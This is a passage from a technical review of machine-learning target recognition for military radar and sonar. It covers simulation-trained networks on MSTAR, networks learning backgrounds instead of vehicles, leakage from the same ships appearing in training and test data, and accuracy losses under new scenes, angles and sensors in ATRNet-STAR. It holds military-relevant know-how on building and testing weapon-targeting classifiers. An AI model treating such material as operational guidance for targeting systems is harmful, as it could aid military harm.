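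The background is easier to correct. Kim and colleagues trained eight CNNs on SAMPLE's simulated images, and the networks scored between 36% and 79% on the measured images. They then added noise and randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the darker parts of each training image, which are mostly ground and shadow, while changing the brightest parts of the vehicle less. All eight networks scored between 87% and 95% after these changes. When they pasted the measured vehicles into other MSTAR backgrounds, the scores stayed between 87% and 94%. This is good evidence that random variation can compensate for an unrealistic background, but SAMPLE cannot show whether it also compensates for an inaccurate vehicle model.

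*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also uses SAMPLE and notes that the simulated backgrounds are more benign than the measured ones. The dataset is still useful for studying this difference because each pair of images shows the same vehicle from the same angle.

### Training on simulation and testing on measurement

In 2022, Camus and colleagues ran a harder test by simulating the ten MSTAR vehicles with the imperfect models from the internet. They evaluated the networks on the larger version of the standard MSTAR test, which includes three T-72s and three BMP-2s. None of the methods that had worked on SAMPLE scored above 27.2% without random shifts, or above 54.5% with them. Training had shown no sign of trouble, so the developers could not have detected the failure from simulated data alone.

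Their own method raised accuracy to 75.3%. It randomly varied the resolution, background, noise and vehicle position in every round of training, to make the measured images more likely to fall within the range covered in training. It also used adversarial training, which changes each image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. Removing adversarial training from a version that used a ResNet-18 cut accuracy from 66.7% to 50.5%.

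*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared the simulators MOCEM and Salsa using the same vehicle models and materials. Salsa gave better results than MOCEM, and combining the two was slightly better still.

| Study | Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM | 75.3% |
| October 2025 | MOCEM | 80.6% |
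| October 2025 | Salsa | 86.4% |
| October 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa | 87.9% |
| August 2026 | Salsa, nine ground surfaces | 87% |

In the combined test, the network labelled 20.4% of the T-72 images as T-62s. Counting the two as one class, "main battle tank", raised overall accuracy to 92.1%. The merged class would be enough for a user who only needs to find tanks, but not for one who needs to tell two armies apart by the models they drive.

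The August 2026 study by Camus and colleagues examined echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Networks trained without these echoes scored 77.9%. Adding the echoes raised accuracy to only 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, but to between 82.3% and 86.4% with rough ground, depending on the surface. Finding the best surface required checking each one against measured images, which a developer may not have. Training on all nine rough surfaces together gave 86.5%, and averaging five networks gave 87%, so the developer does not need to know the surface in advance.

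Networks trained on measured MSTAR images reach 99% accuracy, but their training data include the test vehicles and the ground around them, so this is not a fair benchmark. A network trained only on simulated images reaches 87% without that advantage, which is better evidence that it recognises the vehicles themselves.

Simulation-trained networks are better compared with a network trained on real images of a different specimen. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained an older CNN on one version of the T-72. Its accuracy was 71.6% on the other versions and 93.4% on the version in the training set. For the BMP-2, the figures were 67.7% and 80.5%. Their simulation-trained networks scored 77.2% on the T-72s and 80.2% on the BMP-2s. The comparison covers only two types and favours simulation, because the researchers used a newer network, heavier image variation and averaging only with the simulated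 data. It still suggests that imperfect simulated images can be about as useful as real images of one specimen.

MSTAR is also an easy test for simulation. The researchers matched the radar's known resolution and noise level, and the vehicles stood in open fields. The same group has used this test since 2022, so its methods may have become suited to it. Camus and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a second test, which used different targets and a different radar, and reported similar results. The team that trained the networks never saw the second test's images.

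### What simulation can replace

Simulation can replace most of the measured images that a network needs to learn how a known vehicle looks from different angles. It can also supply correctly labelled images of the vehicle with its turret turned, with fuel drums missing or on different ground. In a 2022 test on five vehicles, increasing the number of simulated images from 386 to 2,215 raised accuracy from 64.1% to 78.8%.

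How well simulated training data works depends on the task. Song and colleagues trained five networks to align radar images with ordinary aerial images. All five scored 3.5 to 35.6 percentage points higher after training on simulated pairs than on real ones, although the simulated pairs had more precise labels for the matching points. Alignment depends mainly on geometry, which a simulator can calculate accurately. Mapping land cover depends more on the texture of real surfaces. For that task, training on simulated data gave a score of 23.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap, compared with 31.4 to 37.3 for real data.

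A simulator cannot supply details its users do not know, such as the shape of a secret vehicle, an improvised cage welded onto a turret, or a fault in the radar. Networks that make simulated images look more realistic do not solve this problem. Camus and colleagues explained in 2022 that such networks need measured images to learn from and cannot correctly retouch vehicle types absent from those images.

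Simulated images are also a poor substitute for measured ones in a final test, because they may share the errors of the simulated training images. In the August 2026 study, networks trained on all nine ground surfaces averaged 93.6% accuracy on simulated test images and about seven percentage points less on measured images, even though the researchers had altered the simulated test images to imitate the gap between simulation and measurement. The October 2025 study concludes that measured images are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished network than for training it. A military with only a few real images of an enemy vehicle would therefore do better to keep at least some of them for testing.

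## Learning the background instead of the target

A network trained on plenty of correctly labelled data can still rely on a spurious cue that fails elsewhere, such as the ground under each type of vehicle. In sonar, the cue can be the sound of one particular ship. Spurious cues often raise test scores because the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data.

### Why a weak signal favours spurious cues

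Suppose a network has to separate tanks from trucks in noisy images. The vehicle indicates the right answer 70% of the time and the ground 90% of the time, with independent errors. The best way to combine the two cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the vehicle and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the ground. Because the ground has the larger weight, it determines the answer whenever the cues disagree, so the network that minimises the training loss classifies every image by the ground and scores 90%. At a new site where the ground is unrelated to the type of vehicle, it scores 50%, although the vehicle alone would have given 70%.

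The same ground does not reduce accuracy when the image is clearer. If the vehicle's appearance indicates the right answer 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60. That outweighs the ground whenever the two conflict, so the network scores 99% at both sites.

Large networks can also come to rely on spurious cues because they can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, simulated 3,000 training examples in which a spurious cue matched the label 90% of the time. The true features had 100 times the noise variance of the spurious ones, but a classifier that used only the true features could still have achieved an error rate of about 16%. The best small model had an error rate of 28.5% on the group of examples it handled worst. Very large models had a lower average error than the small model,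 but their error rate on their worst group was about 55%, which is worse than guessing. They fitted the training data perfectly by using the cue for most examples and memorising the rest. Similarly, when a CNN identified blond hair in photographs, with gender as the spurious cue, its error rate on the worst group rose from 25.6% in the narrowest version to more than 60% in wide ones.

Wrong labels can also make a network more likely to learn a spurious cue. If the ground matches the vehicle type in 900 of 1,000 training images, a network that recognises the vehicles has no exceptions to memorise, while one that recognises the ground has 100. If 40% of the labels are wrong at random, those numbers become 400 and 420, so the advantage of learning the vehicle shrinks from 100 images to 20. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for linear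 classifiers with more weights than training examples. They argue that information missing from the input acts like label noise, so a faint target should have a similar effect. However, training methods that resisted label noise in their simulations did not clearly outperform ordinary training on real images, and Qiao and Low suspect that the problem is less pronounced in practice.

A network can also learn a cue because it is simpler than the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network whose correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, but a third input matches the answer in nearly every example. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Most examples then have low loss, which leaves little training signal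 for the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the cue holds and 0% where it fails, even though the true rule is free of noise.

The proof applies only when the exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that when their share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule as well and retains the cue. Recognising a tank from the arrangement of its bright points is similarly more complex than measuring the brightness of the surrounding grass.

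### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR since 2004. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach found several recognition methods scoring highly by using clutter shared by the training and test images. In 2018, a network trained on clutter alone was more than 40% accurate, four times the rate for guessing. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the shared background as one of MSTAR's deficiencies. They add that some researchers crop the images from 128 to 64 pixels across to reduce its influence, which makes published scores hard to compare.

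In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into target, shadow and background. They trained a CNN on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images.

| Visible in the test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and background | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
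| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the background lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, nearly as much as the 71 points lost by hiding the target. These losses probably exaggerate the importance of both, because the training images contained no large black areas. Shaya avoided this problem by training separate networks on images with the same part blanked out as in the test. A network given only a central square containing the vehicle scored 98.5%. The vehicle and its immediate surroundings therefore contain nearly all the information the task requires, but a network trained on whole images does not learn to do the task with them alone.

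Accuracy also varied widely by vehicle type. Given only the background, Belloni and colleagues' network recognised 70% of the BTR-70 troop carriers but none of the T-62 or T-72 tanks. It also labelled 97% of the trucks correctly, though it may have defaulted to "truck" when uncertain. It recognised 99% of the air-defence guns from the target alone and 80% of the bulldozers from the shadow alone. The network appeared to rely more on the background for several vehicle types when the training images were not randomly shifted.

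Shaya's network scored 73.3% without the vehicle, from only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of each image. Blanking out a smaller central square raised the score only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the background rather than concentrated beside the vehicle. A small CNN trained from scratch scored 61.8% with the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% with an 8-pixel frame.

ATRNet-STAR, the newer dataset with 40 vehicle types, has the same problem. With the vehicle blanked out by a square, a network scored 63.3% on the standard test, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Vehicles in this dataset are not always centred, but the position of the square probably explains little of the score, because a network given only that position scored 5.2%. A more likely contributor is the standard test's random split, which puts nearly identical views of one vehicle on the same piece of ground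 into both the training and test sets.

Pre-training on other radar images did not reduce reliance on the background. With the vehicle removed, the radar-pre-trained SARATR-X network scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points more than the network pre-trained on photographs. The two networks scored nearly the same on whole images. Shaya suggests that pre-training on radar may teach a network to model the texture of terrain, but has not tested this.

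### How much credit the background gets

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the background and other regions of an image contributed to the answers of networks trained on whole images.

They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the target, shadow and background, and the payoff is the network's pre-softmax score for the correct type. The method reveals the three regions one after another and records how much the score rises when each appears. A region's Shapley value is the average of its increases over all six orders.

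Suppose the score is 0 with every region hidden, 5 with only the target visible, 3 with only the background and 2 with only the shadow. The target and background together score 10, which is 2 more than their separate scores combined. The shadow always adds 2, so the whole image scores 12. The background adds 3 when it is revealed before the target and 5 when it is revealed after. Each happens in three of the six possible orders of revealing the regions, so the background's Shapley value is 4. The target's is 6 and the shadow's is 2. These values add up to 12, so the background's share is a third. Because a region can lower the score, Li and colleagues divided each value by the sum of the absolute values.

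| Network | Weights (millions) | Background | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
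| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

The background received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of the eight networks it received more than the target. The most accurate network used the background most. AM-CNN was only one point less accurate, but its background share was little more than half as large, so a developer could not have told from the test scores which of the two relied more on the background. In A-ConvNet, the background's share rose early in training, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory would suggest.

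Part of the explanation is that each vehicle type in MSTAR has a typical ratio of target brightness to background brightness that is nearly the same in the training and test images. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect how strongly it reflects radar.

Li and colleagues expressed the ratio of the mean target pixel to the mean background pixel in decibels, as 20 times its base-10 logarithm. They then rescaled the background of each image to give it a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB. For example, to change an image from 17 dB to 12 dB, they would multiply its background by 10^(5/20), or 1.78. This reduced the background's share of the credit, but networks with many weights still used the background. Rescaling doesn't change the texture of the grass, and Li and colleagues conclude that large networks can memorise that texture too.

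ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 55% when trained on MSTAR alone and 98% when first pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Pre-training also reduced its use of the background, but its background share was still the highest of the eight networks. The smaller networks were not pre-trained this way, so size alone may not explain the differences in the table.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Li and colleagues filled each hidden region with faint random noise, and a different filling could change the percentages. The outlines of the targets and shadows come from computer models of the vehicles and do not always match the images, so some echoes from a vehicle may count as background.

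Measuring how often a network would be wrong on different ground requires replacing the background, because a background share of 40% does not mean that 40% of the answers would be wrong. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Pasting a vehicle into another image can leave unnatural edges, which may account for some of the fall.

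### The same ships in training and test

A network meant to learn what tankers sound like can instead memorise the individual tankers in its training data. It then recognises tankers in a test only if the same ships appear there. This overlap between training and test data is called data leakage, and it is common in sonar research because of how researchers prepare recordings.

A ten-minute recording yields 120 five-second clips. If a random split puts 80% of them in the training set, a test clip from the middle of the recording has a 96% chance of being next to a training clip. The two clips capture the same ship through the same hydrophone, in the same weather and at almost the same distance. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no earlier papers in the field had disclosed how they split their data. It provides splits of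 two common datasets, ShipsEar and DeepShip, that keep all clips from a recording in the same set. ShipsEar has only 90 recordings, so its test set has just one recording each for dredgers, fishing boats and mussel boats.

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect of leakage by splitting the same data in two ways. One split was random, and the other kept all of a ship's recordings on the same side and grouped recordings without ships by day. They tested two older datasets, DeepShip and VTUAD, and their own UniqueShip, which has 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships. The ranges in the table cover two kinds of spectrogram.

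| Dataset | Network | Random split | Ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | Swin (transformer) | 82–89% | 35–42% |
| DeepShip | Swin (transformer) | 69–71% | 58–59% |
| UniqueShip | Swin (transformer) | 78–83% | 62–67% |
| UniqueShip | ViT (transformer) | 83–84% | 62–65% |
| UniqueShip | MobileNet (CNN) | 66–73% | 58–62% |

The largest fall in accuracy, on VTUAD, was for a transformer, a type of network that compares different parts of the input with one another. With the better kind of spectrogram, the CNN fell from 72.8% to 61.7% on UniqueShip. The transformers lost 16 to 19 points in the same comparison, so they memorise ships too. Leakage also changed which network ranked first, with ViT the most accurate on the random split and Swin on new ships.

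VTUAD is an extreme case because the version tested has only 93 ships, five of them tankers. Keeping any ship from appearing in both the training and test data leaves very few tankers to learn from and perhaps one to test on, which probably explains part of the drop. The 11-point drop on UniqueShip better indicates how leakage alone affects a CNN, because the five classes in that test include 3,175 ships.

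Recording more ships improves accuracy more than recording the same ships for longer. In tests with the Swin network, doubling the number of distinct ships while keeping the hours of recordings fixed raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Doubling the hours from the same ships raised it by 0.8 to 1.3 points. If these trends continued, gaining five points would take about four times as many ships, or at least 14 times as many hours.

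Hashemi and colleagues also trained a second program to predict whether the Swin network would classify a clip correctly, using information about the ship but not its sound. Always predicting "correct" was right 61.7% of the time. Using the ship's identity raised this to at least 76%, while using only its distance from the hydrophone, which was never more than 2 km, made almost no difference. They take this as support for the idea that networks memorise ships, but it is more direct evidence that some ships are consistently easy to classify and others consistently hard. Errors on clips of the same ship are therefore correlated, and the 122,878 clips in this analysis amount to far fewer independent trials.

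There is better evidence that networks can learn to recognise individual ships. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained networks to identify the exact ship in a recording, and the networks' first answers were correct more than 53% of the time. The test clips came from different recordings than the training clips, so the networks must have used something that persisted across recordings.

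Leakage may also explain why some published sonar results are close to perfect. Soti and colleagues tested a compact CNN on ShipsEar and got 99.1% accuracy, but nobody can trace the clips in that version of the dataset back to their original recordings. They cite another study that split ShipsEar by recording, in which a ResNet-18 scored 64.0%. Soti and colleagues split DeepShip by recording too, and their CNN's best F1 score on it, averaged over the four ship types, was 0.72.

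ResNet-18 has about 71 times as many weights as the compact CNN, but its F1 score on the validation data was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.65. When Soti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95.1%, their ResNet-18 reached 99.5% on the training data but only 62.1% on held-out recordings. Leakage is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is not proven because the original paper omits some details of its split. Even the F1 score of 0.72 may be too high for new ships. DeepShip has 609 recordings of only 265 ships, so splitting the data by recording can still put the same ship in both the training and held-out data.

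A network can also learn to recognise the recording equipment. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) trained a CNN to recognise a ship when it passes again. One measure was the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For recordings from ShipsEar, a Spanish dataset, this was 0.857 when the candidates also included ships from IARA, a Brazilian dataset. It fell to 0.560 when all the candidates came from ShipsEar, because the network had mostly recognised the Spanish harbour and its hydrophones.

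Tyagi also found hidden duplicates in IARA, where several files could come from one pass of one ship. Merging them reduced the number of test recordings from 115 to 99 and the network's first-choice accuracy from 41% to 25%.

### When the background is legitimate evidence

One reply is that the surroundings are part of the evidence, and that a good analyst uses them too. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) argues instead that the background has no meaningful connection with the target and so cannot help recognition. It reports that the accuracy of two CNNs on MSTAR fell as the background became brighter. That result shows that strong clutter can interfere with recognition, but it does not rule out useful information in the background.

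Some of the signal outside a vehicle's outline comes from the vehicle. Its shadow depends on its height and shape. Belloni and colleagues point out that echoes reflected between the vehicle and the ground can also carry information about its height. The brightness of the grass can also carry information about the vehicle if software scales each image to the same range, because a very strong echo from the vehicle then makes its surroundings look darker. Cropping an image tightly around the target discards some of this evidence.

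These effects cannot explain most of the results from images with the vehicle removed. Shaya scaled each image using only the visible pixels, so the hidden vehicle could not affect their brightness. Evidence from the vehicle should also remain useful in new scenes, but on ATRNet-STAR the accuracy of a network that saw only the background fell from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in new ones.

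Surroundings can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose a tank is three times as likely as a truck to produce a particular radar image, and tanks outnumber trucks four to one in the woods where the radar took it. The combined odds are 12 to 1 in favour of a tank. In another region's woods, where trucks outnumber tanks four to one, the odds are 3 to 4, so "truck" is the better answer. A network that learned the first region's proportions would still classify the image as a tank.

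Using the background is justified when its connection with the target also holds where the system will operate. This is more likely when the connection has a physical cause. Ships need water, for example, so a ship-shaped object in a field is probably something else. A habit such as parking tanks under trees is weaker evidence, because an opponent can change it quickly. In MSTAR, the connection between a vehicle type and its patch of grass presumably comes from where the staff parked the vehicles, which is unrelated to where an army will park them. Testers can check whether the background still predicts the target at sites left out of training.

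The same reasoning applies to individual ships. A hydrophone at a harbour entrance may record the same ferries every day, so recognising each ferry is a sensible way to determine its type. Testing the network on the same ferries on later days would be fair for that purpose, but it would be poor evidence of how the network would classify a warship that was not in its training data.

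## New scenes, viewing angles and sensors

A network that has learned to recognize vehicles rather than the ground around them can still fail somewhere new, because a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the surroundings and the radar. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a network's training data and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of images *x* and vehicle types *y* is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*), where P(*y*) is how common each type is and P(*x* | *y*) describes how images of that type look. Moving from woods full of tanks to woods full of trucks changes P(*y*), while a steeper viewing angle or a different radar changes P(*x* | *y*).

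### Lost information and unfamiliar images

A new scene, viewing angle or sensor can make images less informative, or it can leave them just as informative but unlike the training data. Suppose trucks give an average reading of 0 and tanks an average of 4, with noise of standard deviation 1. A network trained on these readings learns a threshold of 2 and is wrong 2.3% of the time.

| Change after training | Error with the old threshold | Error with the best new threshold |
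|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Wet ground adds 2 to every reading | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Trees lower the average tank reading to 1 | 43.2% | 30.9% |

On wet ground, half the trucks exceed the old threshold, but moving it to 4 restores the original error rate. Under trees, the old threshold misses 84% of the tanks, and no threshold gets the overall error below 30.9%. Training on the new conditions would therefore remove nearly all the extra errors on wet ground, but only about 12 of the 43 percentage points of error under trees.

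### How angle and surroundings change a radar image

A radar places each echo according to its distance. A vehicle's roof is closer to an airborne radar than the ground beneath it, so the roof appears shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. The vehicle also blocks the beam and casts a shadow on its far side. On flat ground, the length of the layover is the vehicle's height multiplied by the tangent of the depression angle, and the length of the shadow is the height divided by that tangent.

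| Depression angle | Layover of a roof 2 m high | Length of its shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 30° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |

Software given the angle could calculate the vehicle's height from any of these shadows, but a network trained only at 15° has no examples of short shadows.

As a vehicle turns, some of its bright parts fade from the radar image much sooner than others. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a flat side two metres long returns a strong echo only while it faces the radar to within about half a degree, but a corner where three surfaces meet at right angles stays bright over tens of degrees. Camus and colleagues therefore call for training images at finely spaced angles, particularly in azimuth, the direction from which the radar views the vehicle.

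Trees and buildings can remove information as well as change the image. At a depression angle of 45°, an eight-metre tree leans eight metres towards the radar in the image and casts an eight-metre shadow behind it. A vehicle five metres behind the tree is in the shadow and returns a weaker echo. If the vehicle is five metres in front of the tree, echoes from the upper part of the tree overlap the vehicle's echoes in the image. At 15°, the shadow is 30 metres long, so the tree can hide vehicles much farther behind it.

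*SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar changes in the bright reflecting points that software extracts from images. A new depression angle changes the number of points, and a new azimuth changes their type. In woodland, points from trees mix with those from the vehicle.

### The ATRNet-STAR dataset

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology designed the ATRNet-STAR tests to measure several of these shifts separately. A drone flew around parked vehicles at heights of 120 to 400 m and recorded them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. It carried radars in two bands, X (3.1 cm wavelength) and Ku (2.1 cm). Each view produced four images, one for each polarisation (the combination of horizontal or vertical waves sent and received). The resolution is 0.12 to 0.15 m, at least twice as fine as MSTAR's.

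The 40 vehicle types are all civilian: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. The dataset has 194,324 images from five scenes: 83,465 from a city, 63,597 from a factory, 30,720 from sandstone ground, 8,448 from bare soil and 8,094 from woodland. The woodland and bare-soil images cover only 11 of the types. Shaya points out that the total counts every image twice, because the dataset stores each one in two coordinate systems. The tests below use the 97,375 images in ground coordinates.

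| Test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 types | 68,091, chosen at random | the other 29,284 |
| Matched, 50 types | 18,071, including MSTAR's ten types | 17,603 |
| New scenes | 19,584 from sandstone and bare soil | 77,791 from the city, factory and woodland |
| New depression angles | 22,520 at 15° | 74,855 at 30°, 45° and 60° |
| New azimuths | 18,636 from 0° to 60° | 78,739 from 60° to 360° |
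| New band | 27,711 in X band | 27,763 in Ku band |
| New polarisations | 24,361 sent and received horizontally | 73,014 in the other three combinations |

The new-band test leaves out the city, where the drone recorded only X band. For the depression-angle test, Liu and colleagues give totals of 24,361 and 73,014, but these repeat the polarisation figures, apparently by mistake. The table uses Shaya's counts at each angle.

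### Accuracy under each shift

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks. The table includes three CNNs (ConvNeXt, ResNet-34 and HDANet), two transformers (ViT and SARATR-X) and LDSF, which combines a CNN with a graph of reflecting points. HDANet also learns to outline the target, and SARATR-X is pre-trained on radar images.

| Test | ConvNeXt | ResNet-34 | HDANet | ViT | SARATR-X | LDSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
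| Matched, 40 types | 96.0% | 91.7% | 89.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Matched, 50 types | 81.6% | 72.9% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| New scenes | 16.5% | 18.0% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 19.5% | 29.7% |
| New depression angles | 43.1% | 37.2% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 39.9% | 28.3% |
| New azimuths | 21.1% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 29.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| New band | 88.4% | 83.8% | 79.5% | 65.7% | 89.2% | 60.9% |
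| New polarisations | 83.1% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 53.6% | 84.6% | 55.1% |

Random guessing among 40 types would be 2.5% accurate. All six networks were far less accurate in new scenes and at new angles, so the problem is not limited to CNNs. Accuracy in the matched test also did not predict which network would perform best under new conditions. HDANet was seven points behind ConvNeXt in that test but 17 points ahead in new scenes.

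The matched scores probably overstate how well a network recognises a new view, because the random split gives a test image a 97% chance of having at least one other polarisation of the same view in the training set. The task is also finer-grained than many military ones, since mistaking one small car for another counts as a complete error.

### New scenes

ConvNeXt identified 17.9% of the vehicles in the city, 14.4% in the factory and 4.2% in woodland. The woodland score is close to the 2.5% expected from guessing among all 40 types and below the 9.1% expected from guessing among the 11 types present. HDANet reached 27.6% in woodland, so the trees had not hidden everything that distinguishes the vehicle types.

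The 4.2% also doesn't hold for every ConvNeXt. Shaya trained another version on the same split and got 20.0% in woodland and 22.8% overall. SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' test but worse in Shaya's, so small differences between networks on this split may reflect how researchers trained them.

Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8% in new scenes. Blanking out everything beyond a square around the vehicle, in both training and test images, raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%. The distant background therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still outside the vehicle's box. The remaining loss could come from that ground, from hidden parts of the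 vehicle or from overlapping echoes.

Xiong and colleagues combined a CNN with a transformer that compares the reflecting points. This network scored 31.8% in new scenes, 37.8% at new depression angles and 27.1% at new azimuths. In woodland it scored 27.9%, slightly below the 28.4% that LDSF scored in their version of the test. They suggest that LDSF benefits in woodland from distinguishing types of reflecting point.

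### New viewing angles

A ConvNeXt trained at 15° was 63.2% accurate at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Shaya repeated the experiment with every combination of training angles, always using 230 images per type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away.

Adding a second or third training angle did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. For vehicles at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, while splitting the images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%. Training on both sides of the test angle, at 30° and 60°, gave 71.3%. When the number of images is fixed, images close to the expected angle are therefore more useful than images spread widely.

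A network trained at 60° scored 82.8% on held-out images at that angle, compared with 22.4% for one trained at 15°. Near-duplicate images probably inflate the higher score, but the 60-point gap suggests that most of the loss comes from the unfamiliar angle and that steep views are not inherently much less informative.

A larger angular gap also reduces accuracy more in the case described earlier, where some types lack images at the test angle but most others have them. The drop was 13 points at a gap of 45° and 12 at 30°, but only two at 15°. The depression angle is known on board the aircraft, so a recognition system could compare it with the angles of the images available for each type and pass doubtful cases to an analyst.

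New azimuths were harder still. ConvNeXt trained on views from 0° to 60° scored as follows in the other five sectors:

| Azimuth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60° to 120° | 26.2% |
| 120° to 180° | 13.5% |
| 180° to 240° | 19.9% |
| 240° to 300° | 10.6% |
| 300° to 360° | 36.6% |

The ranges 60° to 120° and 300° to 360° both border the training range, but the network did better on views from 300° to 360°. A likely reason is that most vehicles are nearly symmetrical. The view from 20° to the left of the nose is roughly a mirror image of the view from 20° to the right, so every view from 300° to 360° has a mirrored counterpart in the training range.

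Poor accuracy at new azimuths matters in practice because enemy vehicles can face any direction. If a military has only a few images of a vehicle, all taken from one side, a network trained on them may fail when the vehicle turns.

### New radar bands and polarisations

ConvNeXt lost only eight points when the band changed from X to Ku, and 13 when the polarisation changed. It scored 84.6% in the reverse test, from Ku to X. A different wavelength changes how strongly each part of a target reflects, but the corners and edges stay in the same places. Xiong and colleagues likewise find that polarisation mainly affects texture and brightness.

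These tests change much less than a move to another radar would. In the polarisation test, nearly every test image has a horizontally polarised counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle in the same place at the same angle. Images from both bands have the same fine resolution and went through the same processing. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a change of resolution or a move from aircraft to satellite, either of which could remove detail.

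LDSF's performance dropped far more than ConvNeXt's in these two tests. LDSF uses the phase of the radar echoes as well as their strength, and Liu and colleagues explain that phase is more sensitive to changes in the radar and the viewing angle. Phase may help separate a vehicle from its surroundings, but a network that relies on it can end up working well only with the sensor it was trained on.

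### Finding the vehicle as well as naming it

Liu and colleagues also tested detectors, which must draw a box around the vehicle and identify its type. A detection counts if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. The score is average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall, averaged over the vehicle types.

| Test | Faster R-CNN | DiffDet4SAR | SARATR-X |
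|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 types | 88.3 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| New scenes | 35.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| New depression angles | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 |
| New azimuths | 26.9 | 28.7 | 22.9 |
| New band | 72.9 | 75.1 | 87.5 |
| New polarisations | 58.3 | 61.2 | 75.3 |

SARATR-X was the best of the three models under matched conditions and the worst in new scenes. The other two were Faster R-CNN, a standard CNN detector, and DiffDet4SAR, which starts from random boxes and refines them in steps.

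In woodland, Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 30.7 and DiffDet4SAR 32.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors separate targets from clutter better than classifiers do, perhaps because the boxes used in training show which part of each image is the vehicle. These scores are not directly comparable with ConvNeXt's 4.2%, which measures accuracy. Every image contains a vehicle, so they also do not measure how often a detector would raise false alarms over empty ground.

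### More training images

On the matched 50-type test, each halving of the training set lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. On the 40-type test, Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 90.8% with 28,800 training images, and Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 96.0% with 68,091. If the number of images explains the whole difference, accuracy fell by about four points per halving.

Extra training images from one viewing angle seem to improve accuracy only at nearby angles. Liu and colleagues trained on about 563 images per type at 15°, compared with Shaya's 230. Their ConvNeXt was nine points more accurate at 30° and four points more accurate at 45°, but one point less accurate at 60°. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments also differed in other details of training.

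### A doubtful comparison with MSTAR

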